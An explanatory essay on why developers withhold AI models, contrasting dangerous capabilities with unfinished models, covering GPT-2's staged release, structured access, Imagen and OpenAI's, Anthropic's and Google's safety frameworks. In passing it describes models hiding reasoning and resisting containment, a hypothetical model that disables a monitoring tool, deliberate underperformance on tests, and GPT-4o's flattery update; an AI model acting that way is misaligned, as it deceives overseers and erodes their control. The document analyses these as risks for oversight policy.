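# Withholding AI models because of their capabilities versus because they are unfinished

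## What does it mean to withhold an AI model, and what are the two main reasons?

To withhold an AI model is to delay, restrict or refuse access to a model that already exists, at least in part. A developer may train a model and then delay its release, offer it only to a few selected customers, or keep it for its own staff. Governments sometimes impose a delay too. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes that decision to "concerns about malicious applications".

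By late 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were debating internally whether to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios. The sources described two separate concerns, and addressing one would not address the other. The first was that the unreleased models were too powerful, since they had made rapid advances in cybersecurity, science and AI research. The second was that the models were poorly controlled, since they were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning.

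The capability ground for withholding is that a model can do something dangerous, however well it behaves by default. The readiness ground is that the model is unfinished: it performs poorly, behaves unsafely, or lacks completed tests or safeguards. (Developers also hold models back to save money, for want of computing capacity, or to keep secrets from competitors.)

### From training to release

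Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous quantity of text and other material. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but doesn't reliably behave well. Post-training makes it usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they don't.

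Developers save snapshots during training, which are versions of the model from particular points in the process. They may also keep parallel versions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards) mentions a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. So "the model" is several files, and it matters which one was tested. An early snapshot may have a fault that later training removes. A test of the final version with every safeguard on reveals little about what an attacker could get out of the underlying weights.

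Developers evaluate a model throughout its development, typically alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications. They then build a system around the model, with an interface, tools and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests. Their own staff often use it first (internal deployment). Restricted access opens it to selected and vetted users, and general availability opens it to any customer who accepts the terms. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API access (a programming interface through which other software uses the model), downloadable, and fully open.

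A developer can stop at any of these points, including before training ends. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, with the largest planned run still on hold at the time of writing. Anthropic reviewed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its own staff use it. A developer can also let staff use a model for months and never sell it.

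Most of these steps can also be reversed. As long as a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer controls every copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends gradual hosted release partly because the provider can update or shut down all copies if a problem appears. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, feed their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

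*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back once they are public. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards through further training and share the altered version.

Even a hosted release is only partly reversible, because people keep what they got from the model while they had access. A criminal may still have a working attack program, and a competitor may have used the model's outputs to train a smaller model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this technique, known as distillation, can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model in internal use already acts on real systems, so stopping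 before public release does not remove every danger.

### Capability and propensity

The two reasons depend on different facts about a model. A model's capability is what someone can get it to do by trying hard. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try", and distinguishes having an ability from showing it. For example, a model that refuses every request for a computer virus may still be able to write one.

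This is why testers look for dangerous capabilities with the model's refusals suppressed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for tracking severe dangers, calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to bring out the model's capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun to rewrite the framework.

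Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary or test conditions, whether or not anyone asked for it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. They start from the standard model of capability, in which the probability of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the ability of the system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

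P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of a tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, and A scales the peak of the resulting hill-shaped curve to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both get less on average than they could.

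Decisions about release have to account for behavioural tendencies that can be either too strong or too weak. More training to refuse may reduce harmful answers but also make the model useless to a nurse asking about overdoses. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested six families of models and predicted their behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. However, they tested low-stakes tendencies: a preference for red over blue, appetite for risk, extraversion, and willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge. The finding is a reason to measure both capabilities and propensities, but it is weak evidence about how well anyone can measure deception or sabotage.

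Policy documents increasingly call for assessments of both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI, providers must examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses propensity to judge how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, and adds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A developer can therefore show much more firmly that a model is dangerous or badly behaved than that it is not.

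### Four ways to be unfinished

"Not ready" can mean that a model performs poorly. It invents facts, writes broken code or loses track of a long task, which mostly hurts the people who rely on it. "Not ready" can also mean that a model behaves unsafely. Such a model may be competent but still act in ways that harm its user or others. One example is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which led OpenAI to say that it would treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. More serious cases involve misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not intend.

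When testing is incomplete, no one has found a disqualifying fault, but testers haven't looked hard enough to be confident that there isn't one. Under the OpenAI framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evaluation before it recommends release. The missing test may well concern a dangerous capability, so a developer can delay a model because testing is unfinished, then continue to withhold it because of its capabilities once the results arrive.

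Finally, a model can be unfinished because its safeguards are incomplete. The model works and has been tested, but its filters, monitoring or access checks either do not exist yet or have not withstood attack.

### Two questions that separate the grounds

A single delay can mix several of these reasons. Two questions help to pull them apart. They are a device introduced here for the purpose, and no developer's policy supplies them:

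- Would the developer release an equally capable model that behaved better?
- Would it release a weaker model that behaved the same?

Heron is a hypothetical model that a company has trained for programming work. It can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. In tests, it also switches off a monitoring tool in about one in fifty long tasks. The company postpones the launch.

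If the company would release an equally skilled Heron that always left the monitor alone, but not a less skilled one that kept switching the monitor off, then it is withholding the model because of the tampering, and the reason is readiness. The reason is capability if the company would accept the tampering in a less skilled Heron but would withhold the skilled one even if it behaved perfectly, because a criminal could ask it for an attack.

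A company may object only to the combination of a model's skill and its behavior. In that case, it would accept a model that can break into computers or one that sometimes disables monitoring, but not a model that has both traits.

If the company would accept neither, the reason is harder to identify. Each fault may be enough to prevent release, so fixing only one would not help. Or neither fault may be the reason, and the company may be waiting for a test result, a filter, or enough chips to serve its customers. The questions change only the model, so they cannot show whether something outside it is missing.

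### Where missing safeguards belong

Suppose Heron's engineers fix the tampering. Heron is still skilled at breaking into software, and the company decides to sell it to the public behind a filter that blocks requests for attacks. Heron itself now works and behaves well, but the filter isn't ready. The unfinished filter is a readiness problem, though the company needs it only because of what Heron can do, which is a capability problem. Missing safeguards therefore fall between the two grounds.

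In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released two products with the same underlying weights, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (*System Card*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general release with extra safeguards. When they detect a cybersecurity task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Because the trained model is the same, the difference in safeguards explains why one is public and the other restricted. Anthropic judges that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", so somebody still had to decide how much protection was enough.

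OpenAI applies the same idea through capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. At the "High" level, safeguards must be in place before deployment, and at the "Critical" level, they must also be in place during development. A model that reaches a threshold can therefore still be released if the required safeguards are in place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

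This middle ground largely disappears with open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter and train away its refusals. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models should set their capability triggers more conservatively. Waiting for safeguards is a temporary reason to withhold a hosted model, but it could become a permanent one if the developer means to publish the weights.

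| | Capability ground | Readiness ground |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A user who turns the model's abilities to harmful ends | The model's own errors or unsafe actions, even with an honest user |
| Evidence needed | What the model can do when testers push it hard, with refusals out of the way | How it performs and behaves, and which tests or safeguards are missing |
| Remedy | Safeguards against misuse, restricted access, or a less capable model | More training, more testing, or completed safeguards |
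| Does vetted access help? | Yes, if the vetting keeps out people who would misuse the model | Little against bad behaviour, though a small trial can expose faults |

The OpenAI framework makes the same distinction for vetted access. It lists safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, and it includes limiting access to trusted people only in the first list. A background check on a hospital or a bank confirms who the customer is but doesn't affect whether the model will delete the customer's files. Starting with a small group of users can still help when a model is unready, because problems can be found while few people are exposed to them, but those users are testers, and their trustworthiness is mostly irrelevant.

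## What is a staged release, and what did the first one show?

In a staged release, a developer opens access to a model in steps and gathers evidence between them. The best-known early case is GPT-2, which OpenAI released over most of 2019. On 14 February that year, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). It was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening with a page or so of coherent prose. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset.

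The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It also knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to keep their number small at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

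GPT-2 was unfinished in obvious ways. It repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. Even on familiar subjects, only about half of its samples were reasonable. OpenAI withheld it for its capabilities, not for these flaws, since it released a weaker model of the same kind on the first day. OpenAI later judged that misuse would become more likely as such models became more reliable and coherent, so fixing the flaws would have strengthened the case for holding GPT-2 back.

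### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It changed its stance in May, according to MIT Technology Review, and adopted what it called a staged release, in which it would publish larger and larger versions while selected partners studied the biggest ones. The third version came out on 20 August with a progress report, OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019). The full model followed on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

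| Date in 2019 | Parameters of the version released | Credibility score out of 10 | Who could use the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | not reported | OpenAI, with a demonstration for journalists |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | OpenAI and selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 | OpenAI and selected partners |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 6.91 | Anyone |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

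For the May release, OpenAI weighed how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that the 355-million-parameter version carried much less risk than the full model, and that many others could already train an equivalent model.

### What the studies between releases found

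The credibility scores come from Cornell University, where Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's output. They imitated a disinformation operation, in which a person generates many samples and picks some to show. In one group of readers, 72% judged the resulting articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November, Cornell had compared the model sizes, and OpenAI took the small gain in credibility from 6.72 to 6.91 as a reason to release the full model.

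Both readings are defensible. In August the comparison was with professional journalism, and in November it was with a model that was already public. But the November comparison has a weakness that can affect any staged release. If each release only has to seem like a small step from the previous one, a developer can eventually release a much more capable model without ever having to justify the total increase.

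*All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) later reported the Cornell experiments. Brundage had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI. Readers mostly could not tell machine-written text from human writing, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. Of all the findings, the one about policy views bears most directly on OpenAI's original fear, and it appeared in print a year after the last release. It is only partly reassuring, because, as an article on the research for the think tank Brookings points out, Russia's Internet Research Agency, a major source of misinformation in the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench attitudes rather than change them.

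OpenAI also trained a classifier to tell the full GPT-2 model's output from ordinary web text, and it reached a detection rate of about 95%. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why the difference matters, suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Out of 10,000 articles, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about five in six of the articles it flagged would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be.

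Among OpenAI's outside partners, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that they could produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well detectors could identify GPT-2's output after the model was fine-tuned on specialised text.

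OpenAI also looked for real misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. A search like this is more likely to find amateurs who talk in public than a government that hides its work, so it provides the least evidence about the best-funded adversaries.

### The replication and the cost to defenders

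The day after the February announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that anyone could train a similar model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months. In August, OpenAI reported speaking with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size model.

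Two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience of language modelling trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI's final release. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted code from another text generator, Grover, and spent about $50,000 on cloud computing. The model's results were similar to GPT-2's on most test datasets, and they put the weights online. OpenAI's delay had kept a model of this size out of public hands for at least six months. Some of that time was due to restraint by other developers, such as the AI company Hugging Face, which also decided not to release a large GPT-2 model.

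Critics thought the delay hurt defenders more than attackers. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington who helped build Grover, made this case in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). Grover could both write and detect fake news. It recognised its own articles with 92–97% accuracy, and GPT-2's with 96% without having trained on them. Zellers argued that defenders therefore need the weights of the strongest generators, while a serious adversary can train one, as the largest Grover cost only $35,000. He also complained that OpenAI had shown its best model to journalists while researchers working on defences got a weaker one. Howard shared the worry, because a foreign power could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign but many of the small organisations that might resist it couldn't. He also saw value in the extra time the delay gave, and ended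 up undecided.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the same magazine, objected on other grounds in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He argued that access controls make sense for weapons that destroy things, but that a technology that deceives loses most of its power once everyone knows about it. His example was Photoshop, which is available to anyone and has mostly made people more sceptical of photographs. He still accepted a short delay with a fixed end date. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

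The complaint about defenders is strongest for the period before May. From then on, OpenAI shared the larger models with partners and published about 250,000 samples from each version under each setting, so that others could work on detection without the weights. Zellers' team still shared its model more widely, giving the largest Grover to over 30 research teams after checking who they were, while OpenAI named four partner organisations. None of these critics measured how much defensive work the delay prevented, so the size of its effect on defenders is unknown.

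OpenAI published the full model in November, hoping to help researchers detect GPT-2's output. It also cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse and said the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. Others had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule, by then less to prevent misuse than to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

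### What each purpose needs

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the GPT-2 release, describes the interval between stages as time to analyse risks and benefits. The interval can also give society time to adapt. This helps when a model is withheld because of its capabilities, since the model stays just as dangerous but the people exposed to it become better prepared. For instance, banks can repair software and newspapers can learn to check sources, but only if they know what is coming and use the time.

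When a model is withheld because it is unfinished, a staged release can help the developer find its faults. This works only if people use the model that the developer intends to release, and the developer can correct it before the next stage. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in successive sizes was poorly suited to this, because the 355-million-parameter version and the full model might have different faults. OpenAI tested GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias and published the problems it found, but it didn't delay the release to fix them. Later staged releases have more often offered one model to a growing number of users, which is a better way to find faults.

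Gathering evidence while harm is limited can help whether a model is withheld as unfinished or as too capable, but it reveals faults better than misuse. In a trial with 1,000 users, a fault that appears once in every thousand tasks will soon show up. But if only one person in 100,000 would attempt something seriously harmful, there's a 99% chance that the trial includes no such person. Vetting the users makes the trial safer but even less informative about misuse. A first stage without incidents is therefore better evidence that a model works than that it would be safe to release to everyone.

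### From release or secrecy to controlled access

With GPT-2, OpenAI decided which files to publish. In 2020 it gave approved users access to GPT-3, the successor, through an interface and kept the weights on its own servers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, turned this approach into a general theory. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use, and a developer can offer the tool without giving away the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

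Structured access requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures, such as turning away anyone who wants to use a language model for medical diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing those limits by altering the model or building their own copy.

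Shevlane argues that selective publication can't achieve what structured access does, because users learn either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft, for example, released its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but they could find a substitute online and then use the model however they liked. The main objection to structured access is that it gives technology companies too much power. Shevlane answers that outside bodies could make decisions about access, or governments could regulate them.

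Solaiman gives that objection more weight. Her six levels of access are meant to show that openness lets more people audit and study a system but makes misuse harder to control. Developers can also screen users at several of the levels. She found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2, and that large companies tended to keep their most powerful ones closed. As she notes, this may reflect greater risk, but large companies are also best able to build such models and keep them closed. The pattern alone therefore can't show that safety was the motive.

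### Imagen, withheld on both grounds

In 2022, Google researchers presented Imagen, which generates pictures from written descriptions, but chose not to release it. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) gave both kinds of reasons. The capability concern was that people could use such a model for harassment and misinformation. The other reasons were faults in Imagen, which tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Part of its training data also came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

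Imagen was also worse at drawing people. Raters saw a generated picture beside a real photograph and chose the one that looked more real. They picked Imagen's about 39% of the time overall and 44% of the time when pictures of people were excluded. A rate of 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

The two sets of reasons call for different remedies. Cleaner data might reduce the stereotypes, but an unbiased Imagen could still produce a fake photograph for a harasser, and better pictures of people would make that fake more convincing. Saharia and colleagues wrote that Imagen was unsuitable for public use "at this time" and promised to look for a way to release it that would allow outside audits without unrestricted access. They didn't say whether either set of reasons alone would have been enough to withhold the model.

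### Stages with open weights

Later that year, Stability AI tried to stage the release of Stable Diffusion, another image generator, by offering a hosted version before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days. A hosted stage lasts only as long as the developer can keep the weights secure, and giving them to selected researchers is also risky because any of them can pass on a copy.

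A developer can't recall published weights, so what it learns from one stage can only affect the next. In August 2019, OpenAI warned that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plans for the full model. A developer therefore needs to gather the important evidence before publication, including evidence of what users could turn the model into. Middlebury researchers studied this by training GPT-2 on extremist texts. A developer can release a hosted model to a small audience and adjust it along the way. With open weights, the practical choices are to release a weaker model first, as OpenAI did, or to test the model privately before publishing it.

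### Iterative deployment

OpenAI now favours what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable systems and using experience with each to make the next one safer. In its 2025 account of its approach to safety, the company says it once expected a sudden jump to world-changing AI. It therefore thought the best preparation was to treat existing systems, such as GPT-2, with more caution than their apparent power called for. It now expects continuous progress, and argues that with iterative deployment, real use reveals risks that theory would miss, society adapts more easily because the changes are small, and people get the benefits sooner.

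Brundage, who had since led OpenAI's policy work and left the company, accused it of "rewriting history" about GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. The events of 2019 do fit badly with the contrast OpenAI draws. After the first refusal, it released GPT-2 in small steps and studied the effects of each, which is close to what it now recommends. Its view of the original danger has changed more clearly. By April 2025, OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

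The case for iterative deployment depends on how much developers can learn from one model about the next. Nine months of watching for fake news would have revealed little about a later model that could break into computers. OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. The case also depends on the harm at each step being small enough to recover from. OpenAI accepts that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits, and says it might then test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model develops. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra to selected users, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

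## How does a dangerous capability become a reason to withhold a model?

OpenAI had no written rule for withholding models when it held back GPT-2. The largest developers now set out in advance which abilities would worry them and what they would do if a model had one. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, such policies have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

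### From a threat to a decision

A capability decision starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and which obstacle an AI model would remove for them. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm counts as new if nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

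Three areas pass this test: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from this framework in April 2025 because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm, so the fear of fake news behind the GPT-2 decision would no longer trigger any action.

The law sets a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI still thinks monitoring after release deals with this better than testing beforehand. On publishing the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

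The next step is to set thresholds. OpenAI has two for each area, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented ones.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
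| Cyberattacks | Automates entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws across many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new forms of attack |
| AI research | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates the research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

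A model qualifies for a Critical rating in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is a program that takes advantage of a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.) The second is that, when told only in broad terms what to achieve, it can invent new ways to attack well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish.

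OpenAI then runs a set of automated tests on every covered model, having decided beforehand which scores count as a warning. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include practical problems such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, and if OpenAI intends to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune the model. Because a model might deliberately underperform, OpenAI either looks for a way to overcome this or assumes a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

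These tests only approximate the danger, because a model that can explain a laboratory technique can't necessarily help someone make a weapon. OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, but that a high score doesn't prove the model has reached it. The company can therefore order slower and more expensive studies, such as laboratory experiments or attempts by outside specialists to misuse the model. Its Safety Advisory Group then uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed the threshold.

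If it has, staff write a second report on safeguards. They list the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model as OpenAI plans to release it, match each with protections, and estimate the remaining risk. They might argue that malicious users can't get past the refusals, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that nobody with access would attempt such an attack. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a different kind of release. At this point a dangerous capability can become a reason to withhold the model, and OpenAI either delays the release until the safeguards are good enough or offers the model to fewer people.

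When a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A skilled model that ignored its limits could break out of the systems meant to contain it. A model that comes under review because of its skill may therefore fail that review because it tends to behave badly.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the leadership will do what it wants and that neither the advisers nor the board would manage to stop it. The critique gives no example of the leadership overruling an objection, but the framework gives the advisers no veto. Who does the underlying work is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times*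 reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains.

The critique is more persuasive about the wording of the thresholds, which could lead two honest reviewers to opposite decisions from the same test results. The High level for biology refers to helping novices, but that could mean enabling one novice in ten thousand or nearly all of them. The High level for cyberattacks depends on automation, yet a model could make human hackers far more effective long before it replaced them. OpenAI also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that could describe almost any amount of protection.

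### The missing rules for Critical models

The rules are least complete for the most dangerous models. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model. It wrote that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and that it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 followed its finding that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 28 September the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers protections during research, internal use and public release. But the company does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness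 Framework by early December.

OpenAI did describe the safeguards it had built for Astra before releasing it, but outsiders had no earlier standard for Critical models to compare them with. Writing down a threshold and its safeguards in advance is valuable largely because it makes both harder to adjust once a finished model is waiting to be sold.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, applies them to weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation. It also covers possible ways to handle models that might undermine human control. Before releasing a model that reaches one of the levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does the same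 before large-scale internal use of models that reach the levels for AI research. Google added manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, so the same persuasive model could trigger a review at Google but not at OpenAI.

### Acting without proof

Tests are often inconclusive, and the developer must then decide whether to risk being too cautious or not cautious enough. Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with required protections against misuse and theft. Level 3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

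Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections, while stating that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for them. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

One reason for doubt was an experiment in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Claude Opus 4's system card, those with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%. The groups were small, and making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan. Still, the difference was too large for Anthropic to say confidently that the model offered little help.

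The new protections included separate AI systems that checked requests and answers for dangerous biological information in real time. Anthropic also paid people to find ways around these filters. To make the weights harder to steal, it limited how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Because the protections were ready, customers got Claude Opus 4 on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the less demanding Level 2.

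Similarly, in July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI later confirmed in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had crossed it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applied the same reasoning to Astra, which the company confirmed as Critical about three weeks later.

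Whether such caution makes sense depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a model may or may not be able to help with a major attack. If it can, releasing it without safeguards creates a 2% chance of an attack that costs $100 billion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Safeguards would prevent 90% of that loss and would cost $40 million, including the cost of turning away honest customers by mistake.

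If testers put the chance that the model is dangerous at 10%, safeguards prevent an expected loss of 10% × 90% × $2 billion, or $180 million, for $40 million. Nine times out of ten the alarm would be false, yet the company should still act on it. More generally, safeguards are worth their cost when

p > C / (rL).

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the expected loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, C is the cost of the safeguards, and r is the share of that loss they prevent. With these numbers, p has to exceed about 2.2%.

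Now suppose that withholding the model would cost $500 million. With safeguards in place, the remaining expected loss is only $20 million, and the company would spend another $460 million to remove it. The same doubt can therefore justify safeguards without justifying withholding the model. The case for waiting would be much stronger if the safeguards weren't ready or prevented only a small part of the loss.

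Taken literally, "cannot rule out" applies even when the chance of danger is one in ten thousand, and in this example the $40 million would then prevent an expected loss of only $180,000. Somebody has to decide what chance is small enough to ignore, and neither company has published a figure. The developer also pays for a false alarm itself, while most of the cost of a missed danger falls on other people, so a company that counted only its own costs would demand too much proof of danger before withholding a model.

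One remedy is a safety buffer, which means that a developer acts when a model comes close to the threshold, in case the tests missed some of its abilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* faults OpenAI for calling its test results a lower bound without adding such a buffer. OpenAI mentions safety margins in its 2026 governance framework but doesn't say how large they are. Google DeepMind sets early-warning thresholds below its critical levels. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

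### What a release adds

A dangerous model can add little risk, because people who want to misuse it may already have other tools that work just as well. On this view, a developer should judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what is already possible. Otherwise the developer may deny honest users a useful model without stopping any attacks.

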